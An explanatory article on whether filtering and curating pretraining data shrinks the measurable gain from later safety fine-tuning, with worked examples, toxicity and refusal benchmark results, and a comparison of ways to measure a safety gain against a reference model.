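# Does Curated Pretraining Data Leave Less for Safety Fine-Tuning to Gain?

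## What is the claim about curated pretraining data and safety fine-tuning?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it in stages and work on safety in two of them. Early on, they curate the text from which the model learns language and facts. Later, they fine-tune the model with a further, much smaller round of training, partly so that it will refuse harmful requests and behave well.

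The claim is that safety fine-tuning may have little left to do if curating the pretraining data has already dealt with much of the harmful behaviour. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developers used both methods. They removed sexual content and sensitive personal details from the pretraining text. They then trained a separate copy of the model on safety data and merged what it had learned with a copy trained for general ability.

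### Pretraining and the base model

Pretraining is the first and largest round of training. The model receives a passage of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the actual next word more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months and uses billions or trillions of examples. The result is a base model, which knows a great deal but isn't yet an assistant. It may respond to a question with an answer or with more questions, because web pages often contain lists of questions.

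This procedure does not favour good text over bad, so a base model imitates whatever it was trained on. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, note that it can readily leak private information or explain how to commit a crime. A base model therefore has tendencies before anyone fine-tunes it. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, use "alignment prior" for one part of these tendencies, the distribution of good and bad behaviours a base model draws from when a prompt gives it a role, such as an AI assistant. Curating the pretraining data is an attempt to shift these tendencies.

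### Removing, rewriting and adding text

The oldest kind of curation is filtering, which removes text. Most developers use simple rules, such as dropping pages from blocklisted web addresses or pages with explicit profanity, according to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026). A more careful filter uses a classifier, a small model that scores each document for harm. Both methods handle context poorly. Anwar and colleagues point out that the same words can be harmful in one place and harmless in another, and that some ugly material, such as the history of slavery, can't simply be thrown away.

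In rewriting, another language model restates a harmful passage in a safer form, perhaps as a warning or a lesson. The third kind of curation adds text that shows good behaviour, such as dialogues in which someone refuses a dangerous request or stories in which an AI system does the right thing under pressure. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) combines all three. It filters data with a classifier, recasts harmful web pages in a safer context, and turns harmful prompts into refusals and educational articles. The added text can also be very short. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) inserts a verdict of "Safe" or "Unsafe" after roughly every hundred words of ordinary pretraining text.

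These methods give models different knowledge. Thorough filtering removes nearly all the harmful material from the training data. Rewriting keeps the subject but presents it in a different setting, and only adding good examples leaves all the bad ones in. Two "curated" base models can therefore give the same number of harmful answers for quite different reasons.

Curation is also hard to study. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which resulted from a meeting of more than 100 researchers and officials, describes curation experiments as expensive, error-prone and slow to give feedback. Testing a new filter properly requires pretraining a new model, whereas researchers can test new fine-tuning examples on an existing one.

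### Safety fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest form of safety fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts, write or generate a good answer to each, and train the model to reproduce those answers. For a request to help poison someone, the good answer is a refusal. Corrections are calculated as in pretraining, so their size depends on how wrong the model was. A model that already gives the refusal a high probability changes very little.

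Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on answers it produces. People compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which ones they prefer, and training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. This training also changes a well-behaved model less. If every answer it produces is an equally good refusal, the scores provide no basis for making one more likely than another.

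Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does without the separate reward model. It trains directly on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, while holding the model near a frozen copy of itself. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, describe the common sequence as pretraining, then supervised fine-tuning, then DPO or a similar step, with the supervised model as the frozen copy. For one pair, the quantity that DPO tries to make small is

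$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log r(y^+)-\log r(y^-)]\big), \qquad r(y)=\frac{p(y|x)}{p_0(y|x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ is the preferred answer and $y^-$ is the rejected one. The model in training gives an answer $y$ the probability $p(y|x)$, and the frozen copy gives it $p_0(y|x)$. The ratio $r(y) = p(y|x)/p_0(y|x)$ is the factor by which that answer's probability has changed since DPO began. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model can move from the frozen copy. The loss falls as $r(y^+)$ rises relative to $r(y^-)$.

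At the first step of DPO, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both ratios in the formula equal 1 and the bracket is zero. The loss is therefore the same for every pair ($\log 2$, about 0.69), whether or not the model was already inclined to refuse. DPO rewards a change in preference from the starting point, so a clean model doesn't begin with a lower loss. Fine-tuning on supervised examples literally has "less to correct" in a clean model, but this is less obviously true for DPO, which may keep lowering the probability of an answer that the model would hardly ever have given.

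The frozen copy is called a reference model. The term is also used more broadly for whatever a gain is measured against: the model's own starting checkpoint (a copy saved before fine-tuning), a rival model, or a fixed baseline that comes with a benchmark. Unless another reference is named, the gains below are improvements on the model's own starting checkpoint.

### The claim, with two invented models

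Suppose a laboratory pretrains two models of the same size on the same amount of text. One, called Plain, learns from ordinary web text, and the other, called Curated, learns from a curated version of it. The laboratory then gives each model 100 harmful requests. The share that receive harmful answers is the attack success rate (ASR), and lower is safer. Plain's ASR is 40% and Curated's is 10%. After both models go through the same safety fine-tuning and face the same 100 requests again, Plain's ASR is 8% and Curated's is 4%.

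Fine-tuning improved Plain by 32 points and Curated by only 6, which is the pattern the claim describes. If a base model already gives fewer harmful answers, the same fine-tuning has less to correct, so its measured gain is smaller. Curated is still the safer model after fine-tuning, so its smaller gain is not evidence that curation spoiled the fine-tuning or was a waste of effort.

Testing the claim requires a comparison in which the models get the same fine-tuning and only the pretraining text differs. Developers who change the pretraining text often change the fine-tuning to suit it. In *Beyond Safe Data*, for instance, Li and colleagues also put their safety verdicts into the fine-tuning examples so that the habit of giving them carries over. This is sensible engineering, but comparing the resulting model with an ordinary one mixes the effects of both stages.

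The claim also applies only if curation lowers the base model's ASR. Some curation may not lower it, because the filter missed important harmful text or because the model pieced the harmful knowledge together from innocent text.

### Three meanings of diminishing returns

It is tempting to call Curated's 6 points "diminishing returns", but people use that phrase for at least three things.

One is the comparison just made, across base models: the amount of fine-tuning stays fixed, the starting model gets cleaner, and the gain shrinks.

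Returns can also diminish as a single model receives more safety data. Suppose the first thousand examples take Plain from 40% to 15%, the second thousand to 10%, and the third to 8%, after which more examples make no difference. This could happen without any curation, because the early examples teach the general idea of refusing and later ones repeat it.

The phrase can also refer to limited headroom, which is the distance between a model's present score and the best score the test allows. Curated's ASR of 10% leaves it 10 points of headroom, so no method could lower it by 32 points. This limit depends on the test. With harder requests, perhaps disguised as fiction or spread over several messages, Curated might start at 50% and have plenty of room to improve.

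Keeping these cases apart matters in practice because their remedies differ. If a model has no room left to improve on a safety test, the laboratory needs a harder test. If adding more safety data brings little further gain, it may need more varied examples or another method. Only the comparison across base models bears on whether curation and fine-tuning do the same job.

### Rival predictions

In this example, fine-tuning again lowers Plain's rate of harmful answers from 40% to 8%, and Curated starts at 10%. Curated's final score of 4% was only one possibility. The rival accounts imply different final scores because the result depends on which harmful answers each stage removes. Out of every 100 answers, fine-tuning fixes 32 of Plain's 40 harmful ones, and curation prevents 30 of the same 40.

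Perhaps the 30 cases that curation removes are all among the 32 that fine-tuning removes. The two stages are then substitutes, because curation handles easy cases that fine-tuning would have caught anyway. After fine-tuning, 8 cases remain with or without curation. Fine-tuning lowers Curated's rate from 10% to 8%, a gain of 2 points, which leaves it level with Plain.

Data curation and safety fine-tuning might instead work independently, meaning that fine-tuning removes the same share of harmful answers from both models. The gain can't be 32 points on both, since Curated has only 10 points to lose. Fine-tuning removed four-fifths of Plain's harmful answers, so it would also remove four-fifths of Curated's, leaving Curated at 2%.

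Curation and fine-tuning could also strengthen each other. A model that has read many examples of careful refusal may need only a little fine-tuning to behave that way consistently, or curation may happen to prevent the cases that are hardest to fix by fine-tuning. Either way, fine-tuning would remove more than four-fifths of the unsafe behavior that remains. Tice and colleagues call pretraining for alignment a complement to later training, which fits both this account and the view that the two work independently.

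The last possibility is that filtering makes safety fine-tuning less effective. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose that a base model pretrained on more toxic text may be easier to correct afterwards, at least up to some threshold, a property they call "alignability". They reason that a model which has seen very little toxic text may not form a distinct internal representation of toxicity. The concept is then entangled with unrelated ones, so an attempt to suppress it affects those too or fails. On this account, a filtered model starts out less toxic but responds less well to correction, and in a bad case it would end above Plain's 8%.

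| How the stages relate | Curated's ASR after fine-tuning | Gain in points | Share of harmful answers removed | Final level compared with Plain's 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | 8% | 2 | 20% | Same |
| Independent | 2% | 8 | 80% | Safer |
| Strengthen each other | 1% | 9 | 90% | Safer |
| Filtering hinders fine-tuning | 9% | 1 | 10% | Less safe |

All the numbers are invented, but the pattern in the third column does not depend on their exact values. The gain on Curated is smaller than Plain's 32 points in every row, including the row where the stages help each other. Every account predicts a smaller gain in points when the starting levels are this far apart, so seeing one is weak evidence for any of them. The share removed and the final level are much more informative.

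In the original example, fine-tuning reduced Curated's rate of harmful answers by 60%, to 4%, compared with an 80% reduction for Plain. This smaller reduction could be partial substitution, where curation had already removed some of the easy cases. It could also be mild hindrance, where curation made fine-tuning slightly less effective but Curated still ended up safer because it started with fewer harmful answers. The totals can't distinguish between these explanations, but it would help to know which requests still succeed against each model.

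The answer may also depend on how much fine-tuning the laboratory does. On the earlier curve, Plain falls to 15%, 10% and then 8%. If the stages are pure substitutes and curation is equivalent to a head start of two thousand examples, then after one thousand examples Curated is at 8% and Plain at 15%, and curation looks well worth the money. After three thousand, both are at 8%, and curation appears to have made no difference on this test.

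## How safe is a base model trained on curated data before safety fine-tuning?

The invented model Curated gave harmful answers to 10% of harmful requests before any fine-tuning. Real curated base models have no single figure, because results depend heavily on the test. They tend to write less toxic text than models trained on ordinary web pages, though they still write some. Writing less toxic text doesn't necessarily mean refusing harmful requests. One heavily curated model refused almost none, while some recent base models refuse about half.

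### Tests for a model that only continues text

A base model may not treat a question as a request, so the older safety tests give it the start of a sentence and check what it writes next. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) uses the first halves of 100,000 sentences from the web as prompts. About 22,000 of these are already toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to make people leave a discussion, and nearly all the rest are not. The model writes 25 short continuations of each prompt, and an automatic scorer called Perspective API estimates the probability that each continuation is toxic. A continuation that scores 0.5 or more counts as toxic.

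One of their two measures is the share of prompts that lead to at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries. For GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, this share was 48% on the non-toxic prompts. That doesn't mean half of GPT-2's text was toxic. If every prompt had the same chance $q$ of producing a toxic continuation on each try, then

$$1-(1-q)^{25}=0.48$$

and $q$ is about 2.6%. In reality some prompts are much riskier than others, so the true average is higher than that, but it could still be far below 48%. A test that takes the worst of 25 answers and a test that takes one answer can give very different impressions of the same model.

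Gehman and colleagues also gave GPT-2 a further round of pretraining on non-toxic web documents. The share of non-toxic prompts that produced at least one toxic output in 25 tries fell from 48% to 23%. Pretraining it on toxic documents instead raised the share to 77%. The text clearly matters, but even after late training on clean text, the model still often produced something toxic within 25 tries.

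The scorer makes mistakes too. When the researchers judged 100 GPT-2 continuations, they agreed with it on 80. Such detectors also overrate the toxicity of text that mentions a minority or uses African American English. If developers filter the pretraining text with the same scorer that later grades the model, some of the text they remove may be text that the scorer wrongly rates as toxic.

*ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen et al., 2022) is a test set of 274,000 toxic and benign machine-written sentences about 13 minority groups. It focuses on hateful statements that don't depend on slurs. Researchers can compare the probabilities a model assigns to the toxic and benign sentences without having it generate any text. This works even for a small model that can't hold a conversation, although assigning a sentence a high probability isn't quite the same as producing it in use.

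### phi-1.5 and its synthetic textbooks

In the third method, people read the model's output and grade it. Li, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Textbooks Are All You Need II* to test phi-1.5, a Microsoft model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable weights). They trained it without a general web crawl. About 20 billion of its 30 billion tokens, or word pieces, came from textbook-like prose written by other language models, and most of the rest was filtered code. They released it without instruction tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback, so any safety benefit had to come from the curated data.

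"Textbooks Are All You Need II" describes a test of 86 prompts written to provoke bad completions, with the results graded by hand. phi-1.5 passed on 47, failed on 34 and misunderstood 4 (the published figures add up to 85). Two web-trained models did worse. Llama2-7B failed on 54 prompts and misunderstood 13, while Falcon-7B failed on 50 and misunderstood 17. Misunderstanding a prompt is little evidence of safety. Excluding those cases, phi-1.5 failed 42% of the time, against 74% for Llama2-7B and 72% for Falcon-7B.

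One prompt began a story in which an AI has just become self-aware after years of taking orders. Falcon-7B continued with a plan to kill the people responsible for its existence. phi-1.5 shifted to a textbook-like passage on theory of mind, the understanding that other people have thoughts of their own. Neither model had any instruction about how an AI should behave, but Falcon-7B's training data presumably contained more science fiction.

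Li, Bubeck and colleagues also compared models on 6,541 ToxiGen sentences and concluded that phi-1.5 was less prone to generating toxic text than some other base models but "not immune".

This is encouraging evidence for curation, but it has obvious weaknesses. The developers wrote the prompts and graded the answers themselves. Their hand-graded counts compare phi-1.5 only with Llama2 and Falcon, which were more than five times larger and came from other companies. The team had also trained a web-only version of phi-1.5 with the same architecture, which would have been a much better comparison. Phi-1.5 still failed on two prompts in five, which leaves plenty for fine-tuning to improve.

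### What filters do to the rest of the model

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, by Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), is the best early source for a comparison in which only the data changes. They pretrained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters each on different versions of two public datasets. Their toxicity filters removed documents that Perspective API scored above a threshold.

The models trained on the most heavily filtered data produced the least toxic text but were also the worst at recognising toxicity. The researchers tested recognition after fine-tuning each model on labelled examples, so the later training didn't make up for what the pretraining data lacked. This is one reason to suspect that including some toxic text in the pretraining data could make later alignment easier.

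Filtering out toxic text also reduced general ability. On C4, a cleaned-up web crawl, the strictest filter removed 39% of the data and lowered average question-answering performance by 2.7%. A filter that removed 14% lowered it by 1.2%, and one that removed 2% made almost no difference. Longpre and colleagues note that the declines may simply be due to having less text. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because an inverse filter, which removed the *least* toxic 8% of documents, raised average performance by 1.7%.

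Filtering for quality improved question answering, but it also made the models generate more toxic text. The filter kept documents that resembled Wikipedia, books and selected websites. The increase in toxicity may be partly because books score well on quality but contain a lot of profanity and sex. Removing books from the Pile, the study's other dataset, reduced toxic output by about 6%. Removing Wikipedia raised it by about 4%, although Wikipedia was only 2% of the text.

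A developer can therefore curate pretraining data carefully and still end up with a less safe base model, if they select for quality without checking for harm. Knowing that the data was curated isn't enough to judge how much safety fine-tuning the model still needs.

### How much fine-tuning removed

Comparing a released base model with its developer's own fine-tuned version is one way to see how much was left for fine-tuning to gain. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) made this comparison for four models from Meta and Google in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*. The fine-tuned versions are instruction-tuned, meaning the developers trained them to follow requests as an assistant would, usually with some safety training mixed in. The researchers used 2,400 prompts, including 1,000 from the most severely toxic part of *RealToxicityPrompts*, and scored one continuation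 per prompt with a hate-speech classifier.

| Model | Toxic output, base | Toxic output, instruction-tuned | Gain in points | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 2.9 | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 3.7 | 47% |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 3.9 | 78% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0 | 91% |

Llama-2-7B, the most toxic base model, gained the least from fine-tuning. If low initial toxicity were the main limit on the gain, it should have gained the most. But the comparison isn't a fair test, because Meta and Google fine-tuned their models differently, and those differences could easily outweigh a gap of a few points in initial toxicity.

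None of these base models had a rate as high as 10%, even with many prompts chosen for their toxicity, so no fine-tuning method could have improved the rate by 10 points. On 1,000 prompts drawn at random from *RealToxicityPrompts*, Llama-2-7B's rate rose from 2.2% before tuning to 2.8% after it. On 100 prompts about gender, its rate rose from 7% to 15%. A modest average gain can hide a loss on some subjects, although 100 prompts are too few to be sure how large such a loss is.

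Microsoft trained its Phi-3 models, which came three generations after the first phi model, on heavily curated data and then put them through heavy safety fine-tuning. According to the *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024), the pretraining data consisted of heavily filtered web pages and synthetic text, and later training used supervised examples followed by direct preference optimization (DPO). *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes the safety work as a "break-fix" cycle. A red team looked for prompts that drew harmful answers, and the developers added training data to address them, fine-tuned the model again and returned it to the red team.

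After several rounds of fine-tuning, the share of harmful responses to the red team's prompts had fallen by 75% on average. Fine-tuning could therefore still make the model safer after curation, but it is hard to tell by how much, because a 75% fall could be from 40% to 10% or from 8% to 2%. Microsoft charts the rates by type of harm but warns that they are inflated because the red team designed its prompts to cause failures. An ordinary user would see far fewer harmful answers.

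The reference model here is Phi-3 before its safety rounds. Microsoft released Phi-3 only after tuning it for chat, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement or compute the total safety gain since pretraining. Hawkins and colleagues had to leave Phi-3 and Phi-3.5 out of their comparison of base and tuned models for the same reason. There is also no public model that matches Phi-3 in everything except data curation.

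### Writing politely and refusing

These toxicity tests all measure abusive language, so a model could politely explain how to poison someone and still get a perfect score. A base model is also at a disadvantage when a prompt begins by insulting a group and stops at the word "because". Li, Bubeck and colleagues point out that a chat model can decline to continue, whereas a base model has to finish the sentence somehow.

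XSTest is a better test of refusal. It has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program). In Microsoft's evaluation, Phi-2, an earlier model with the same kind of curated data, refused 1.5% of the unsafe prompts and 0.4% of the safe ones (over-refusal). The Phi-3 models refused between 75% and 96.5% of the unsafe prompts, depending on size, and between 12% and 26% of the safe ones.

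In another test from the same evaluation, GPT-4 played a user who tried, over several turns, to get each model to continue harmful content. Phi-2 produced seriously harmful text in 2.9% of cases and the Phi-3 models in 0.3% to 1.0%. The newer models therefore improved by less than 3 points on this test, compared with more than 70 points on refusals. Some of this gap probably reflects the difficulty of the tests, but much of it must come from counting serious harm rather than failures to refuse. A model can fail to refuse and still produce nothing dangerous, perhaps because it lacks the necessary information or goes off topic.

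Phi-2 is the closest public substitute for a Phi-3 model without safety tuning, though it is smaller and older. The comparison also assumes that Phi-2 had no safety tuning, which Microsoft does not state in its evaluation. If it had none, heavy curation for educational value produced a model with almost no tendency to refuse.

Fine-tuning can teach a model to refuse harmful requests after pretraining. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li and colleagues trained an ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter model to compare with their own method. They used FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages filtered for quality and safety. After standard fine-tuning that included safety data, the model's attack success rate on direct harmful requests was close to zero.

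Further fine-tuning has almost nothing left to gain on requests of that kind. The result doesn't show how much filtering had already reduced harmful responses. Measuring that would require the same model's rate of harmful responses before fine-tuning, and the rate for a second model with the same architecture trained on unfiltered text. Even a low rate before fine-tuning would need careful interpretation, because a small base model may avoid harm simply by being bad at helping.

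### Base models that already refuse

Web pages now contain a great deal of chatbot output, including refusals. A base model trained on a recent crawl might learn to refuse without anyone having planned it. If so, the possible gain from safety fine-tuning has been shrinking even without deliberate curation, and even a model like Plain would start with a lower rate of harmful responses than if it had been trained on an older crawl.

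*Base LLMs refuse too*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, gave this idea some early support. It tested three base models on 100 harmful instructions and counted answers that opened with phrases such as "I cannot" as refusals. The base models refused 48% of the time on average, against 90% for the chat versions. According to the post's summary, both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models weren't refusing at random.

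The training data for two of the three models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, included text from after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The third, LLaMA 1 7B, had no such text but also refused about half of the harmful requests, which is a real problem for the chatbot explanation. Unlike the other models' refusals, however, LLaMA 1's were short and blunt. Many were what the post calls "incompetent" refusals, statements that the model doesn't understand or doesn't know how. People wrote sentences like that online long before chatbots did, and a test that counts opening phrases can't distinguish them from refusals on moral grounds.

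The comments under the post raise other explanations. Google filtered Gemma 2's pretraining data to reduce unsafe output, and the developers of Qwen2 mixed instruction data and text from earlier Qwen models into pretraining, so neither is a base model in the older sense of one trained only on raw web text. The wording of the prompt also matters. In one reported check, Pythia 12B, an older model with well-documented training data, refused 13% of harmful requests in a plain exchange between a user and an assistant. When the prompt also described the assistant as helpful and polite, the model refused all of them, though many of the refusals were again incompetent. A base model continues the text it is given, and in most text a polite assistant doesn't help with harmful requests.

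Later measurements of refusal in base models vary widely. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), the base version of Llama-3.1-8B refused 21% of harmful prompts and 1% of harmless ones, while its fine-tuned versions refused 98% or 99% of the harmful ones. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports little refusal in a base checkpoint of OLMo, an open model family, and near-universal refusal in every fine-tuned checkpoint. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026), the base version of Olmo-3-7B, a newer model in that family, refused 56.3% of the unsafe XSTest prompts and 5.5% of the safe ones.

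Olmo-3-7B's developers have published its training data, so researchers can check the chatbot explanation against it. Wang and colleagues collected 1,800 documents from the model's training sources that contain paragraphs beginning like a chatbot refusal, for instance with "As an AI". The model therefore had refusals to imitate, but testing whether they caused its behaviour would require training a second model without those documents.

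Researchers also disagree about what fine-tuning adds to a model that already refuses. They study this by looking for a "refusal direction", a pattern in the model's internal activity that separates harmful requests from harmless ones and seems to control refusal. The LessWrong post found that in Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5, the direction from the chat model also controlled refusals in the base model, and concluded that fine-tuning had strengthened a mechanism that was already there.

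The two stages look much less alike in Llama-3.1-8B. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* reports that suppressing the fine-tuned model's own refusal direction cut its refusals of harmful prompts from 98% to 1%, while suppressing the base model's direction in the same fine-tuned model cut them only to 95%. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found a weak precursor of the later mechanism in a base model, which resembled it about twice as much as chance would predict. The resemblance didn't grow over 13 checkpoints from late in pretraining. This evidence suggests that fine-tuning mostly builds a new refusal mechanism, even where the base model's refusal rate suggests that half the work is already done.

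Phi-2 scored 1.5% on the unsafe XSTest prompts, while Olmo-3-7B scored 56.3%. The two teams used different graders and possibly different prompt formats, so the exact gap means little. Still, a difference this large suggests that removing bad text and showing a model how to refuse are separate tasks. Maini and colleagues deliberately showed their model how to refuse by putting refusals into the pretraining text. Other developers may be including refusals by accident, and a filter that removes machine-written pages could remove those refusals too.

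Even Olmo-3-7B had considerable room to improve. It gave harmful responses to 27.3% of the unsafe prompts, which is the most that fine-tuning could remove. It refused 56.3% of them, nearly 44 points short of a perfect score. The gap in refusals is larger because many of the responses that weren't refusals weren't harmful either.

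## How is a safety gain measured against a reference model?

The measured gain from fine-tuning depends on how it is calculated as well as on the test. With the same scores before and after fine-tuning, one measure can show a much smaller gain for a cleaner base model than for a less clean one, while another shows equal gains for both.

### Four measures of a gain

Let $h_0$ be a model's attack success rate (ASR) before fine-tuning and $h_1$ its ASR afterwards. The simplest measure is the gain in points, $h_0-h_1$. Dividing this by $h_0$ gives the relative reduction, the share of harmful answers that fine-tuning removed.

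The odds of a harmful answer are $h/(1-h)$, the number of harmful answers for each safe one. At an ASR of 50% the odds are 1 to 1, and at 10% they are 1 to 9. The change in odds is the odds before fine-tuning divided by the odds after it.

The share of headroom closed is the gain divided by the starting model's headroom. If a perfect model would score 0%, this is the same as the relative reduction. The two differ if the grader makes mistakes. If it wrongly flags 2% of safe answers, even a perfect model scores 2%. A fall from 11% to 3% is a relative reduction of 73%, but it closes 89% of the headroom. The two also differ for scores that ought to rise. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate, for instance, rose nearly fivefold, from 21% to 98%, which closed 97% of the headroom.

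All four measures depend on the reference model. *Safe Transformer* (2026) describes a model with an explicit internal safety signal and an average ASR of 2.15%. Compared with its base model, at 24.13%, the gain is 22 points, a relative reduction of 91% and a 14-fold cut in odds. Compared with an ordinary supervised fine-tune of the same base model, at 16.59%, the gain is 14 points, a relative reduction of 87% and a ninefold cut in odds. On one set of prompts with extra text appended, the new model's ASR was between 18.6% and 20.4%, which was lower than the base model's 29.6% but much higher than the supervised model's 5.8%.

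Percentage points are the natural measure of how many harmful answers fine-tuning prevented. Ratios are better for comparing how well fine-tuning worked on different models, but they are unstable when the rate of harmful answers is near zero. On a test of 100 prompts, going from 11 harmful answers to 1 cuts the odds of a harmful answer about 12-fold, but going from 11 to 2 cuts them only about 6-fold.

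### Why the starting model matters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually rewards good answers while penalising the model for moving away from a reference model, here its own starting checkpoint. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the goal as maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[R(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0)$$

Here $R(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $p$ is the model in training and $p_0$ is the reference model. The KL divergence measures how far apart the two models are. It is the average of $\log\,(p(y|x)/p_0(y|x))$ over answers from $p$, and it is zero when the models are identical. A larger $\beta$ increases the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

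The model that maximises this quantity is

$$p^*(y|x)=\frac{p_0(y|x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. The goal can be rewritten as $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*)$. Training can't change the first term. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when $p$ equals $p^*$.

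Fine-tuning of this kind therefore reweights answers the starting model could already give. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the starting model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence. The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to the Boltzmann distribution in physics and to earlier work in control theory.

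Now suppose every safe answer earns the reward $R_s$ and every harmful one earns a lower reward, $R_h$. Adding up the probabilities of the harmful answers, doing the same for the safe ones and dividing makes $Z(x)$ cancel:

$$\frac{h_1}{1-h_1}=e^{-(R_s-R_h)/\beta}\;\frac{h_0}{1-h_0}$$

Fine-tuning multiplies the odds of a harmful answer by a constant that doesn't depend on the starting model. Maini and colleagues measured an ASR of 44% for a standard base model and 11% for their safety-pretrained one. If fine-tuning cuts the odds tenfold for both, the results are:

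| Starting ASR | ASR after fine-tuning | Gain in points | Relative reduction | Cut in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | 7.3% | 36.7 | 83% | Tenfold |
| 11% | 1.2% | 9.8 | 89% | Tenfold |

The starting rates are real, but the tenfold cut in odds is hypothetical. The same fine-tuning shows steeply diminishing returns when measured in percentage points, but no diminishing returns when measured in odds. Measured by relative reduction, it does slightly better on the cleaner model.

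The change in odds gives a second benchmark for the invented models Plain and Curated. Plain's fall from 40% to 8% cut its odds of a harmful answer 7.7-fold. The same cut would take Curated from 10% to 1.4%, slightly below the 2% it would reach by removing the same share of harmful answers as Plain. Curated actually fell to 4%, which cut its odds only 2.7-fold.

The constant applies to each prompt separately, so comparing averages can mislead. Suppose the 44% model has an ASR of 80% on half the prompts and 8% on the rest. Cutting the odds tenfold on every prompt lowers the average ASR to 14.7%, but the odds calculated from the average fall only 4.6-fold. If the cleaner model's 11% is an average of 20% on half the prompts and 2% on the rest, the same tenfold cut lowers the odds calculated from its average 9.2-fold. An evaluator who compared only the averages would wrongly conclude that fine-tuning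 worked twice as well on the cleaner model.

The formula also assumes that all harmful answers earn the same reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows how a few harmful answers with high rewards can reverse the effect of training. For example, suppose safe answers earn 1 and harmful ones 0, except that the reward model mistakenly gives 2 to one harmful answer in a hundred. With $\beta$ at about 0.43, training would cut the odds of a harmful answer tenfold without these errors, but cuts them only fivefold with them. If the laboratory lowers $\beta$ to 0.2 to push harder, training raises the odds by half. Two base models with the same ASR could therefore respond differently to the same reward model, because one gives more of the harmful answers that it scores too highly.

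The DPO loss is derived by rearranging the same solution, but DPO usually starts from the supervised fine-tuned model. If supervised fine-tuning has made two base models alike, DPO starts from the same point for both.

### Win rates, Elo scores and ties

Many evaluations compare answers instead of grading each one as safe or harmful. A judge, a person or another model, sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, as in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021). The win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers one model's answer.

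Elo scores, which come from chess, put several models on one scale. A model that leads another by $D$ points should win with probability $1/(1+10^{-D/400})$, so a 400-point lead predicts ten wins for every loss. Only the differences between scores are meaningful, as *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) notes about its charts. Adding 1,000 to every score wouldn't change those differences. An Elo score alone also can't show how often a model gives harmful answers.

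Ties matter a great deal in safety comparisons because two fairly safe models will both refuse most harmful requests. For example, a judge might compare each fine-tuned model in the table with its own starting checkpoint, considering only whether each answer is harmful. If the two versions' failures are independent, the model that started with 44% harmful answers wins on 41% of prompts, loses on 4% and ties on 55%. The model that started with 11% wins on 11%, loses on 1% and ties on 88%.

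If the evaluator counts a tie as half a win, the win rates are 68% and 55%. With this judge, that rule always gives 50% plus half the gain in points, so the win rate shows the same diminishing returns. If the evaluator drops ties, both win rates are 91%, because each comparison has ten wins for every loss, which is the same tenfold cut in odds. In Elo terms, the leads are 134 and 34 points with half-wins, and 400 points in both cases without ties. Readers can't tell from a win rate whether returns diminished unless the report also gives its rule for ties.

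When ties are dropped, the win rate shows how much fine-tuning reduced the odds of failure only if the two models' failures are independent. In practice, both models often fail on the same difficult prompts. If the fine-tuned model fails only where its starting checkpoint also failed, it never loses, and its win rate is 100% however small the improvement.

Human judges may also break ties on something other than safety. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive answer when both were equally harmless, so their harmlessness scores partly measure evasiveness. They say this is why the scores didn't differ more between a model trained only to be helpful and one trained to be both helpful and harmless.

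A win over the reference model can also mean very little improvement in safety. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer that opens with "I cannot help with that" and then provides the malicious instructions. A judge may prefer it to an answer that provides them straight away, though both are unsafe.

### Over-refusal

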